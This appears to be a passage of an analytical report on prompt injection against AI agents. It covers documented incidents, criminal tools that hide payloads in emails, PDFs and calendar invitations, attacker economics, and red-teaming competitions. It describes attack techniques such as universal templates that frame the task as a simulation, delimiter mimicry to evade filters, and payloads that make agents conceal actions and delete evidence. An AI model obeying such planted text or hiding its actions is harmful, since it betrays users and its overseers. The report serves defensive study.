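AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the attacker got in through a GitHub token with too many permissions, so the break-in was ordinary. The attacker's code failed to run because of a syntax error, and no customer lost anything. A person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater". 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that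 the commands probably wouldn't have worked anyway.

In another campaign, in late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and others, and stole credentials from some of them. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) notes that the account described itself as an autonomous security research agent, but that description gives little information about who was running it or why.

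Most of the campaign relied on ordinary flaws in how projects had set up GitHub's automation. The attacker used prompt injection against only one of the seven targets in Orca Security's timeline, a code project with a Claude-based reviewer. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* reports that the model refused to follow the planted instructions, contrasts this with the successful attack on Cline, and concludes that the model's defences are inconsistent. The defences may be inconsistent, but the two attackers used different texts on differently configured agents, and those differences could also explain the outcomes. Pillar Security also describes a planted prompt from the same campaign that instructed developers' own AI assistants to carry out the theft.

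The case with the firmest attribution involves a company and no known crime. In early December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool was returning error messages containing instructions for AI agents. The instructions told agents to provide information including the user's login name, the computer's public internet address and the agent's operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company admitted sending them, called them a measure against automated abuse and said it would stop. Nobody has shown that any agent provided the data.

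The Alibaba Cloud prompt appeared only in replies to requests with the tool's exact identifying string. Requests with slightly different strings got ordinary errors, and another user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. A criminal could use this kind of cloaking to pick out victims.

### How much skill the attackers needed

The attacks fall into three levels of skill: copying somebody else's working attack, assembling one from published parts, and inventing a new method.

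| Case | Did a working agent obey? | Known loss | Who was responsible | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Almost certainly | Publishing tokens; one unauthorised release | Unknown, perhaps a bounty hunter | Copied |
| Grok and Bankr, 4 May | Yes | $150,000–200,000, 80% returned | Linked to one X account | Known parts |
| Bankr's 14 wallets, 19 May | Probably, according to one expert | About $150,000 | Unknown | Unclear |
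| Zscaler's payment pages | Not shown outside the test | None shown | Unknown | Known parts |
| Amazon Q | No | None | Anonymous person who spoke to 404 Media | Known parts |
| hackerbot-claw's attack on the reviewer | No | None | Account calling itself a research agent | Known parts |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not shown | None shown | The company, by its own account | Unclear |

None of these cases clearly involved a new method. The Cline case is the most intricate, and Cline considers the combination of techniques new, but Khan worked out that combination and the attacker took it from him. The theft from Grok's wallet comes closest to a new method, because the attacker had to understand how two companies' systems worked together. But Morse code was already a known way to disguise instructions, and Bankr had once guarded against orders relayed through Grok.

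These attacks needed little skill because the agents were badly protected, so they show little about the limits of the attackers' abilities. Cline's agent followed instructions from strangers and could run any command, so a better attacker would have gained nothing by using a more sophisticated injection. To learn how skilled criminals are, investigators would need to see them succeed against a well-defended agent.

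### How a case gets into the record

An attack enters the public record only if somebody notices it, tells others and identifies the cause. The Cline attack nearly went unnoticed. The malicious issue was open for five minutes in January, and the company didn't act until Khan went public. Khan spotted the failed nightly jobs because he had been checking them regularly since finding the flaw. Most victims have no outside expert watching them, and attackers can also use the payload to instruct an agent to hide what it has done.

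Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. AWS published its bulletin about Amazon Q on 23 July 2025, six days after the altered release came out. McLaughlin, a reporter for The Information, criticised the company for not admitting the problem sooner. An individual who loses a few dollars may not know whom to tell, and may assume that the agent made a mistake.

Published reports of an attack may leave out the injection. The summary of Cline's official security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes an unauthorised release, and the full description opens with a compromised publishing token. That is accurate, but anyone counting attacks from such summaries would classify this one as credential theft. The same could happen at any company where an injected agent leaks a password and investigators don't find out how it leaked.

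These losses multiply. If half of all victims noticed an attack, half of those reported it, and half of the reports named prompt injection, one attack in eight would be recorded, and two recorded cases would imply about 16 attacks. If only one victim in ten noticed, one attack in 40 would be recorded, and the same two cases would imply about 80. Nobody knows the real rates, and they surely differ between kinds of attack.

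The documented cases all left public traces. Investigators recovered Cline's deleted issue from a public archive, followed Bankr's tokens on a blockchain and found the payment instructions on open websites. Attacks through private mailboxes leave no such traces, so they may be missing from the record only because outsiders cannot see them.

Incident databases add further errors, some of which inflate the count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news reports and summarises them with AI. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes unauthorised payments and financial losses from the sites that Zscaler found, although Zscaler showed payments only in its own test. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) is about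 a demonstration by researchers at Mozilla, although its headline reads like a crime report.

The monitor's entry on Amazon Q, OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), has similar problems. It says safeguards prevented damage, whereas AWS says a syntax error did. It also says nearly a million users were at risk. That figure is close to the 964,000 installations reported in SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), which is the total over the extension's whole history, not the number for the compromised version.

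The AI Incident Database, which has human editors, is more careful. *Incident 1680* attributes the Cline attack to an unknown actor who "reportedly" used prompt injection, and *Incident 1556* is equally cautious about the Grok theft. But the database still depends on published accounts of events.

### What the small number of cases implies

The confirmed cases show that prompt injection can cause losses outside tests. They also show that an attacker doesn't need special access, since a free GitHub account was enough to reach Cline's agent. It isn't known how likely a particular agent is to fall victim, because nobody has counted the agents at risk or the failed attempts against them.

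Like the web scans, the record is evidence against large-scale theft from ordinary users, because such theft would bring complaints even if victims misunderstood the cause. Some governments already publish warnings about AI-assisted theft. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reported that in November 2026 India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, described unauthorised payments at banks and fintech firms. The attackers had altered business records and then let the normal payment process run.

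Prompt injection isn't among the methods in that warning. Another Indian agency said that the criminals behind such attacks got in through unpatched software and badly configured servers. Spain's data protection regulator is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a weakness and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). In both countries, the suspected attackers used AI as their own tool. Under-reporting and the success of such methods may help explain why there are so few recorded injection cases.

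The record is much weaker evidence about a small number of careful attackers. The person who took Cline's token probably had it for two weeks before the package appeared, and chose to use it in a way that thousands of people could see. That package led Bargury to investigate. If the attacker had sold the token or quietly let it expire, the only public signs would have been a deleted bug report, a few failed nightly jobs and an anonymous email.

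## Criminal forums and the incentive to keep an attack secret

Whoever stole Cline's publishing tokens could have sold them, since criminals have long traded stolen credentials on forums. Researchers watch these forums for early signs of new methods, because sellers have to describe their products to attract buyers. In July 2026 Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed forums were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing payloads, and subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

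### What the sellers offer

The email tool hides its payload in white text on a white background. One sample PDF looks like a standard non-disclosure agreement but contains an instruction to send the user's spreadsheets to an outside address. The antivirus scanners on VirusTotal, a file-checking service, did not flag it, because the payload is the only malicious thing in the file. Proofpoint is unsure whether an agent would process text in that part of a PDF.

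The calendar tool looks more useful to a criminal. Some calendars add an invitation before the user accepts it, so a mail agent may summarise the invitation without the user doing anything. In Proofpoint's sample, the payload is disguised as the meeting's agenda. It instructs the agent to upload data to a place the attacker controls and then delete the payload, which would remove the best evidence of the attack.

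Criminals also plan to put payloads in online adverts, for example in the text description of an image. Unlike a payload on an obscure website, an advert can appear on sites that agents already visit. A search of archived pages could also miss an advert that loads separately from the page.

Proofpoint calls these methods experimental but no longer hypothetical, and it has not yet seen criminals use hidden text regularly or on a large scale. Proofpoint shows what the tools produce but gives no success rates, customer numbers or victims. The samples don't look more advanced than published research. Researchers had already suggested using white text, and the sample PDF contains a blunt command of the kind developers train models to refuse.

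### Real demand and doubtful products

An advert for a tool is weak evidence that the tool works. The wider criminal AI market gives some idea of how far to trust such adverts. Most of its products help criminals write scam messages or malware rather than hijack agents, but they reach buyers in much the same way.

*Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Rapid7, concludes that demand is real but the market is unstable and full of hype. Most sellers put a new interface on an existing commercial or open model, often with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The creator of WormGPT, the best-known brand, shut it down in August 2023, and the later products that use its name share none of its code. Rapid7 describes many of the smaller brands as "scam-of-the-month" services, although some do what they promise. None of the products in the survey is a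 tool for prompt injection against other people's agents.

Rapid7 sees AI becoming part of everyday criminal work. *AI in the underground* (2026), from Sophos, another security company, reports more cautiously that only a limited number of criminals have added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people. Sophos did not check whether the products it describes work, but it noticed that a forum administrator had announced a malware tool in almost the same words as a post on X from the day before. Forum members also ask one another for help with basic setup, and several have advertised for prompt engineers. People who already had a reliable way to hijack agents wouldn't need that help, but they would also have no reason to post.

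Sellers have kept posting new adverts for AI services without the usual safeguards, including those described in *'MessiahGPT' AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) and *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026). The security company Bitsight found a 67% jump in chatter about AI agents, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). The increase may have little to do with attacks on agents, because the product Bitsight describes is an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen access to AI models.

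Criminals' own computers provide better evidence than their adverts. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes logs of prompts that Cisco's Talos research team collected from attackers' machines. Novices could make malicious programs that worked to some extent, while skilled users got sophisticated results from the same kinds of models. Talos sorted the activity into writing malicious code, expanding criminal operations, and looking for software flaws, often for bug bounties. Prompt injection against other people's agents isn't one of its categories. However, Talos has these logs because attackers made mistakes, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented.

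On this evidence, a $150 subscription could buy anything from a useful tool to a repackaged public demonstration.

### When secrecy pays more than a prize

Suppose someone finds a payload that reliably makes a popular agent hand over its users' money. If they use it quietly, it brings in money every month until the developer fixes the weakness or a victim exposes the scheme. If they enter it in a competition or report it for a bounty, they receive one payment, some reputation and no risk of prison, but the developer can then block the attack. A person who cares only about money and safety should disclose the attack only when

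*P* + *R* + *L* > *m* / *h*

On the left, *P* is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, *R* is the value of the reputation, and *L* is what the person would pay to avoid the legal risk of using the attack. On the right, *m* is the monthly profit after costs, and *h* is the chance each month that the attack stops working. The attacker earns *m* in the first month, an average of *m*(1 − *h*) in the second and *m*(1 − *h*)² in the third. Over an unlimited number of months, these amounts add up to *m*/*h*.

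The figures below are invented. In each row the expected prize is $5,000 and the reputation is worth $10,000. Legal safety is worth $20,000, except to the person with a career to protect, who values it at $200,000.

| Person with the attack | Monthly profit | Monthly chance of losing the attack | Expected income | Value of disclosing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet thief with few victims | $10,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $35,000 | Keep |
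| Thief running a mass campaign | $20,000 | 80% | $25,000 | $35,000 | Disclose |
| Thief who struggles to cash out | $1,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $35,000 | Disclose |
| Security professional with a career to protect | $10,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $215,000 | Disclose |

The expected prize for this one attack would have to exceed $70,000 to persuade the thief not to keep it secret. If the thief had a one-in-ten chance of winning, the prize itself would have to exceed $700,000.

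Criminals also run contests. Sophos describes one in which a forum seller called ApexDev offers $50 for AI utilities that members create and share. Entering gives members no legal protection, so apart from the reputation, the contest should attract only tools that would earn their makers less than $50 elsewhere. By comparison, the disputed part of the Grok theft alone was worth at least $30,000.

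The inequality assumes that disclosure ends the income, but whether it does depends on how quickly the developer acts. Cline's agent remained vulnerable for more than five weeks after Khan's private report. During such a delay, a dishonest researcher could collect a bounty and keep using the attack, though the developer would have an obvious suspect.

A thief can also steal first and disclose later. In this simple model, a working attack has the same expected future income every month, so the thief has no reason to switch from theft to disclosure unless profits fall or the risk rises. A thief might therefore enter a competition once a method has begun to fail. Prize entries would then include some criminal methods, but only after they had lost most of their value.

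### Willingness, cash and rivals

Many people who could build such an attack would never use it to steal. For them, *L* is so large that no realistic income would outweigh it, and a modest prize is enough to get them to disclose the attack. This greatly reduces the number of potential secret attackers, but not necessarily to zero. If 500 people had the skill and 2% of them were willing to steal, there would be ten potential secret attackers. Nobody has measured either number for prompt injection.

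Turning access into money is also difficult. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014), a Microsoft researcher, points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. A thief therefore needs money mules, people who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form that the bank can't recover. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so thieves are limited more by recruiting mules than by stealing passwords. An attacker who hijacks an agent with access to a bank account has the same problem. Cryptocurrency transfers are much harder to reverse, so an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet is a better target.

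Attackers also waste time on poor targets. Herley calculates how accurately an attacker must choose victims when each attempt takes effort. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to make money, the attempts must succeed at 500 times the rate of choosing people at random. The attacker therefore has to find a visible feature that is at least 500 times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else.

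Agents make this harder because an outsider usually can't tell whether a mailbox has an agent, what tools it has or whether it will follow injected instructions. Cline's agent and Grok's wallet were exceptions because both were publicly visible. They may have been among the first recorded victims partly because attackers could see what they would gain.

An attacker can avoid the problem by sending the same payload to everyone, since a million emails cost little more than a thousand. But Herley notes that attacks on this scale are very visible and alert defenders and rival criminals. That raises *h*, as in the second row of the table. An attacker who wants to avoid notice has to choose a few victims who are worth the effort. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argues that this works only if wealth is visible and concentrated in a few people.

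Someone else may find the same weakness. A researcher might report it, which ends the thief's income from it, or a second thief might use it, which takes part of the money and makes discovery more likely. The more often people find the same prompt injections independently, the less a secret one is worth, and the stronger the reason to disclose it early or use it quickly.

The inequality still holds despite these objections, but together they mean it applies to fewer people. To gain from keeping an attack secret, a person must be willing to commit crimes, able to cash out, and able to find valuable targets without attracting attention.

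### Why most criminals use old methods

Most criminals have a simpler choice because they have no new attack to disclose. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why most internet users come to no harm each year even though so many neglect basic security. They answer that a mass attack must make a profit on average across everyone it reaches. A method that works well in a demonstration can therefore still be unprofitable. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

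Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, argue that criminals avoid building a new attack while the old one is still profitable. They tested this on Symantec's records of attacks against more than a million computers. For each version of a program, the great majority of attacks used one vulnerability, and attackers typically kept an exploit (a working method of using a vulnerability) for two years before replacing it.

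Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, developed the mathematics. In their model, building an exploit has a large fixed cost, while keeping it running costs almost nothing. Its income shrinks as owners update their computers. The best time to introduce a new exploit is

*T* = (1/*δ*) ln[*C*/*r* − *δM*/(*λ* + *δ*)]

Here *C* is the cost of building the new exploit, *r* is the revenue per computer, and *M* is the number of extra computers the exploit would open to attack. *λ* is the rate at which owners fix their computers, and *δ* measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. A higher cost delays the change, while more new victims or more revenue from each brings it forward.

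The data broadly fit. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploits. Allodi and colleagues found one clear exception to the pattern of a single exploit per software version. It was in Internet Explorer, where the second exploit was largely a rearranged copy of the first and so took almost no work to build.

However, the model explains only about 10% of the variation in the number of attacked machines. Symantec's data are more than a decade old and omit any exploit that its products didn't detect. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could arise because very few people can write exploits, although they think competition in underground markets makes this unlikely. Their theory covers only mass attackers, not specialists who pursue a few valuable targets.

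For ordinary criminals, the theory supports Proofpoint's guess that they will keep deceiving people as long as that makes money. It also fits the Cline attack, in which somebody copied Khan's public test instead of inventing a payload. But by the same formula, criminals have reason to switch sooner if cheap generators reduce *C*, or if more people give agents access to money and so increase *M*. A long period with few attacks is therefore poor evidence that the next year will be quiet.

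An exploit for old software keeps working on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the update, but an AI company can change the model behind an online agent for all its users at once. An attacker using prompt injection may then have to find a new payload, so keeping the attack running takes more work. This makes prompt injection less attractive to someone who wants to buy a tool and use it for two years. It favours people who can keep finding new payloads themselves, or sellers who do that work for their subscribers.

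### Why forums miss the best attackers

A criminal can also sell access to an attack instead of keeping it secret, but selling makes the attack easier to lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that a seller finds 100 subscribers at $150 a month, or $15,000 a month in total. Advertising the tool and letting 100 strangers use it might raise the monthly chance of losing the attack to 50%, so the seller could expect to earn $30,000 before losing it. Someone who used the attack alone, with a 10% monthly risk, could expect to earn the same total by stealing $3,000 a month. Anyone who could steal more than that would earn more by not selling.

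A capable attacker who can cash out therefore has little reason to sell. The people who do sell include fraudsters, those whose tools earn little in use, and skilled technicians who don't know how to launder money. The technicians could sell good attacks, so a forum product isn't necessarily poor. But they have trouble proving an attack's quality, because a convincing demonstration may give a buyer enough to copy the payload. Selling to a trusted partner would be safer than selling to strangers on a forum, some of whom work for security companies.

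Sophos acknowledges that some criminals may stay out of forum discussions and quietly explore what AI can do. Larger collections of posts miss them too. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), an academic study of AI in cybercrime, uses CrimeBB, a Cambridge University collection of posts from underground and dark-web forums. CrimeBB can show what forum members discuss and how they regard AI, but not what people who never post are doing.

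Forums are more informative about methods that many criminals know. If each person who knows a method has a 5% chance of advertising or leaking it, a method known to three people has a 14% chance of surfacing, while one known to 50 has a 92% chance. The lack of impressive prompt injection tools on the forums therefore suggests that good methods haven't spread widely among criminals, but it is very little evidence about whether two or three people have one.

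## Public attack competitions

Competitions provide better evidence of skill than forums do, because entrants have to make an agent misbehave in front of a judge to win money, whereas a forum seller can pass off a public demonstration as something new. Organisers also record failed attempts, which criminals never report, so researchers can see how much effort a success took and who put it in.

### How a competition works

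Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, used its website, the Arena, to run the two largest competitions covered here. An entrant chooses a scenario and a model and reads a prepared conversation between a user and an agent. In indirect injection scenarios, the entrant then types a payload into a gap the organisers left in something the agent reads. In one such scenario, a user asks a shopping agent to post a five-star product review, and the gap is in the comment field of an existing review. The entrant has to get the agent to post a one-star review and tell the user it posted five stars. The shop and its tools are simulated.

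The entrant sees the agent's response at once and can revise the payload and try again. The models go by invented names. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, each entrant saw a different set of names, so nobody could pick a model by reputation.

A program then checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by making a particular tool call. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, a language model also scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a threshold of 7. One criterion was always concealment, which required that the agent not mention the planted text or express doubts about it. The language model did not see the payload, which made it harder for an entrant to manipulate it as well as the agent. The other seven scenarios used only the program's check, so an attack could succeed in those even if the agent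 told the user what it had done.

### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge

The earlier competition was much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios between 8 March and 6 April 2025. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. Gray Swan (2025) gives success rates from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

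Besides using indirect prompt injection, entrants could talk to an agent directly and try to persuade it to break its developer's rules, for instance by showing them another patient's medical records. Zou and colleagues report success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. Their combined figure is 12.7%, but dividing all the successes by all the attempts gives 3.4%, so the higher figures probably leave out many failed attempts. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is more informative than either rate, although the two kinds of attack were often aimed at different tasks.

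Five people tied for first place with 924 successes each, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The tie almost certainly means that 924 was the maximum score, so the final scores could not show whether one of the five was far more capable than the others.

The two competitions compare as follows. An attempt is one session with an agent, which in 2025 could include several messages.

| | Agent Red Teaming challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
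|---|---|---|
| Results published | 2025 | March 2026 |
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate by model | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attack had to stay hidden | No | In most scenarios |

### Results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

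Dziemian and colleagues used three kinds of agent in 41 scenarios. Eighteen involved tools such as email or online shopping, 15 involved programming, and eight involved operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The competition lasted three weeks. The final results leave out the four scenarios of a pilot round, so most comparisons between models cover the other 37.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of about 19,600. Entrants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each of the 37 scenarios, but beat Opus 4.5 in only 13. More capable Claude models resisted attacks better. Across all the models, robustness was only weakly linked to scores on a test of scientific knowledge, and the link could easily have been due to chance.

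The requirement to stay hidden lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final message passed the concealment check in only about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5 the share that passed was 24%, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Concealment matters to an attacker who wants to read someone's mail for months, but a thief who can empty a cryptocurrency wallet in one transfer may not care what the agent tells its owner afterwards. The higher rates, which count every harmful action whether or not it was concealed, are more relevant to that kind of theft.

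### Whether success came from skill or persistence

The top 50 entrants, about 11% of the field, made roughly 88% of the attempts and had roughly the same share of the successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with about 80 attempts and two or three successes for everyone else.

Dziemian and colleagues attribute this influence to skill. But if the same 50 people lead both counts, they succeeded in about 3% of their attempts, the same rate as everyone else. They would then stand out for making more attempts, not for succeeding at a higher rate. However, the two counts might have different leaders, and the leaders may have spent more of their time on the hardest models. The 88% figure alone therefore doesn't show that any of the attackers were unusually capable.

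The clearest evidence of unusual ability comes from what the researchers call universal attacks, which work in several scenarios and on several models with only small changes. They looked for successful payloads with very similar wording and found five families that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The next three use formal documents that claim to replace the agent's rules (eight scenarios), elaborate formatting that marks certain rules as urgent (seven), and invented ethical settings for the agent (five).

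Each of the four largest attack families came entirely from one person, a different person for each family. Only the fifth family, which hides commands behind ordinary material such as a job application, came from several people (nine). Without those four individual contributors, the competition might have produced none of its four most widely applicable templates.

Other entrants might also have produced close substitutes for the largest family of attacks. The researchers grouped attacks by wording, so two people with the same idea could end up in different groups. The idea behind the largest family was to present the task as a simulation, game or story, and entrants did this in 9,263 attempts. Those attempts succeeded 3.7% of the time, only slightly above the overall average of 3.2%, so the person behind the largest family seems to have had a much better version of the idea.

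Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label each attempt with the strategies it contained, such as fake reasoning, claims of authority or invented error messages. Even the most successful strategy, fake reasoning, worked only 4.3% of the time, and most of the others worked between 3% and 4% of the time. Knowing a good technique therefore gives an attacker little advantage. Most of the difference in success must come from how well the payload fits the scenario and the model, which a published list of techniques doesn't teach.

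### Why successes kept rising

For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. In Gray Swan's own summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports no sign of a plateau and concludes that more effort always produced more successes. If entrants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, successes should have leveled off as attempts increased.

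However, entrants could keep succeeding without finding new methods. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so an entrant could change a few words of a working payload and score again. Several curves became steeper partway through, which the researchers link to people finding an effective template and reusing it. Automated attack tools also repeat methods. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which thousands of recorded successes were probably rewordings of a few tricks.

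The curves still show that defenders could not have stopped entrants by blocking the exact texts they submitted, because entrants could keep producing variations. But it is impossible to tell from the curves how many different weaknesses the models had, or whether another three weeks would have uncovered a new one.

The number of scenarios in which a model failed is a better guide to that, but the data on Opus 4.5 are thin. It faced 12,000 attempts, an average of about 320 per scenario, spread across well over a hundred people. Every attempt failed in 24 scenarios, but a single leading entrant could have made more attempts than that average on one scenario alone.

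### What happened when researchers repeated the attacks

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and reran them. Attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked on that model again at least half the time.

That is a high rate for attacks that the judges had scored only once. Some of the original successes must have been lucky, because a payload that works one time in 20 will sometimes succeed during a long session. Such payloads lower the average when researchers repeat the test, so the better payloads probably work considerably more than half the time.

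The repeat results also change what a low success rate means. Suppose one attempt in 100 uses a payload that works half the time, and the other 99 use payloads that never work. The overall success rate is 0.5%, the same as for Opus 4.5, but an attacker who has the working payload succeeds half the time. The overall rate mostly measures how hard it is to find a working attack. Once a criminal has found one, the repeat rate is a better estimate of the chance that each use will succeed, provided the next victim's agent is in a similar situation. The researchers repeated each attack in exactly the same conversation, so the rate in another person's mailbox would probably be lower.

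They also measured transfer, the success of an attack made for one model when it is used on another. The results ran mainly in one direction:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least half on repeat | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the weaker models |

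Zou and colleagues saw the same tendency in 2025, when attacks that worked on more robust models also transferred more widely to other models. They suggest measuring an attack's strength by how well it transfers. CAISI, which helped analyze the 2026 competition, highlights this one-way pattern in its commentary and suggests that universal attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. CAISI staff are among the paper's co-authors, so the commentary is not an independent review.

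Two features of the data could exaggerate the pattern. Only 44 of the repeated attacks came from Opus 4.5, and a few people or templates may account for many of them. Entrants could also switch between models, so an attack developed on a weak model and then used successfully on Opus 4.5 would appear to transfer downwards because it already worked on the weak model. The failure of attacks to transfer upwards is harder to explain away, because none of the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, beat Opus 4.5.

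This asymmetry makes practice harder for criminals. Anyone can attack an open-weight model in private as often as they like, but the resulting payloads will mostly fail against the best-defended agents. To attack those agents, a criminal has to practise on the strong model itself, usually through its developer's service, where the developer may notice thousands of suspicious requests. Fewer people are likely to succeed, but a successful attack will probably work on most other models too, so the criminal doesn't need to know which one a victim uses.

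### How far the upper bound extends

Dziemian and colleagues claim an upper bound for a single turn, meaning one user request and everything the agent does in response. They do not present their results as estimates of how often real attacks happen or succeed, mainly because entrants had inside knowledge of the conversation, the target action and the tools the agent had already used. A criminal who wants an agent to hide a particular email would first have to find out that the email exists.

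Other features of the design also helped the entrants:

- The agent always read the payload. A real attacker may send a message that the agent never opens.
- The harmful action was always related to the agent's current task, so it looked less out of place than an unrelated request would.
- The organisers asked AI companies to turn off any separate filters that look for attacks.
- Most of the models ran without their reasoning modes. In the one direct comparison, Kimi K2 gave way to 35% of the repeated attacks without reasoning and 30% with it.

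Realism seems to have made the attacks harder. They succeeded 2.5% of the time in programming scenarios, which the researchers built from real agents' working records, and 4.8% of the time in tool-use scenarios, where a language model or prepared text often supplied the tools' output. The researchers suggest that the realistic material may have looked more like the examples developers use in safety training. Programming tasks differ from email and shopping in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

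In an earlier competition, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), entrants sent emails to a simulated mail assistant and had to get past specific defences, which they could read about beforehand. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes winners who began by imitating the hidden markers that separate the parts of a prompt. They expected a second language model that screened messages for attacks to notice this, so they tried HTML, which contains many of the same symbols. Attacks tailored to a defence in this way show how well the whole system, including its filters, resists attack, whereas the Gray Swan results mainly concern the models themselves.

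But the entrants also worked under limits that a criminal may not face. The main rounds lasted two weeks, while a criminal can spend months on one company's agent. Entrants could plant only one payload in one place and had a single turn to succeed. A real attacker could send a harmless message, study the reply, and then send another, or plant several texts in different places that do damage only when combined. The researchers left such attacks for future work but note that multi-step attacks have already had some success.

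Entrants also couldn't choose their targets, because the organisers fixed the scenarios, including the 24 in which no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded. A criminal can ignore agents that look secure and search for one like Cline's, which gave strangers control over a command line. For that kind of attacker, the weakest agent in use matters more than the average result across prepared scenarios.

The rewards differ even more. The 2026 competition's prize fund comes to about $86 per entrant, or less than $5 per successful attack. In the larger 2025 challenge, the ten leaders each won between about $2,600 and $9,300 for a month's competition. The first theft from Grok's wallet took almost four times the 2026 prize fund. People who work for months towards a sum like that may find attacks that nobody would look for to win a competition prize.

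The published rates are also averages over experts and beginners, so the most skilled entrants can exceed them. The rates are justified as an upper bound for an attacker with a typical entrant's skill who sends a single message and has much less information than the entrants had, but not for a specialist with a tested payload.

CAISI considers competitions particularly useful for testing models that already resist known attacks. This is a good reason to prefer them to fixed benchmarks, but competition data cannot show that the entrants are as good as the best real attackers.

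### Newer models

The models in the 2026 results are now about a year old, and their successors are considerably harder to attack. In July 2026, Anthropic published results from Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also gives the figure for Claude Fable 5.

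| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on the benchmark.

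A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 20% of cases. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or 38%. The weaknesses must therefore be unevenly spread, so that the model fails repeatedly in some situations while repeated attempts achieve very little in others. An attacker who can recognise a promising situation will do much better than average.

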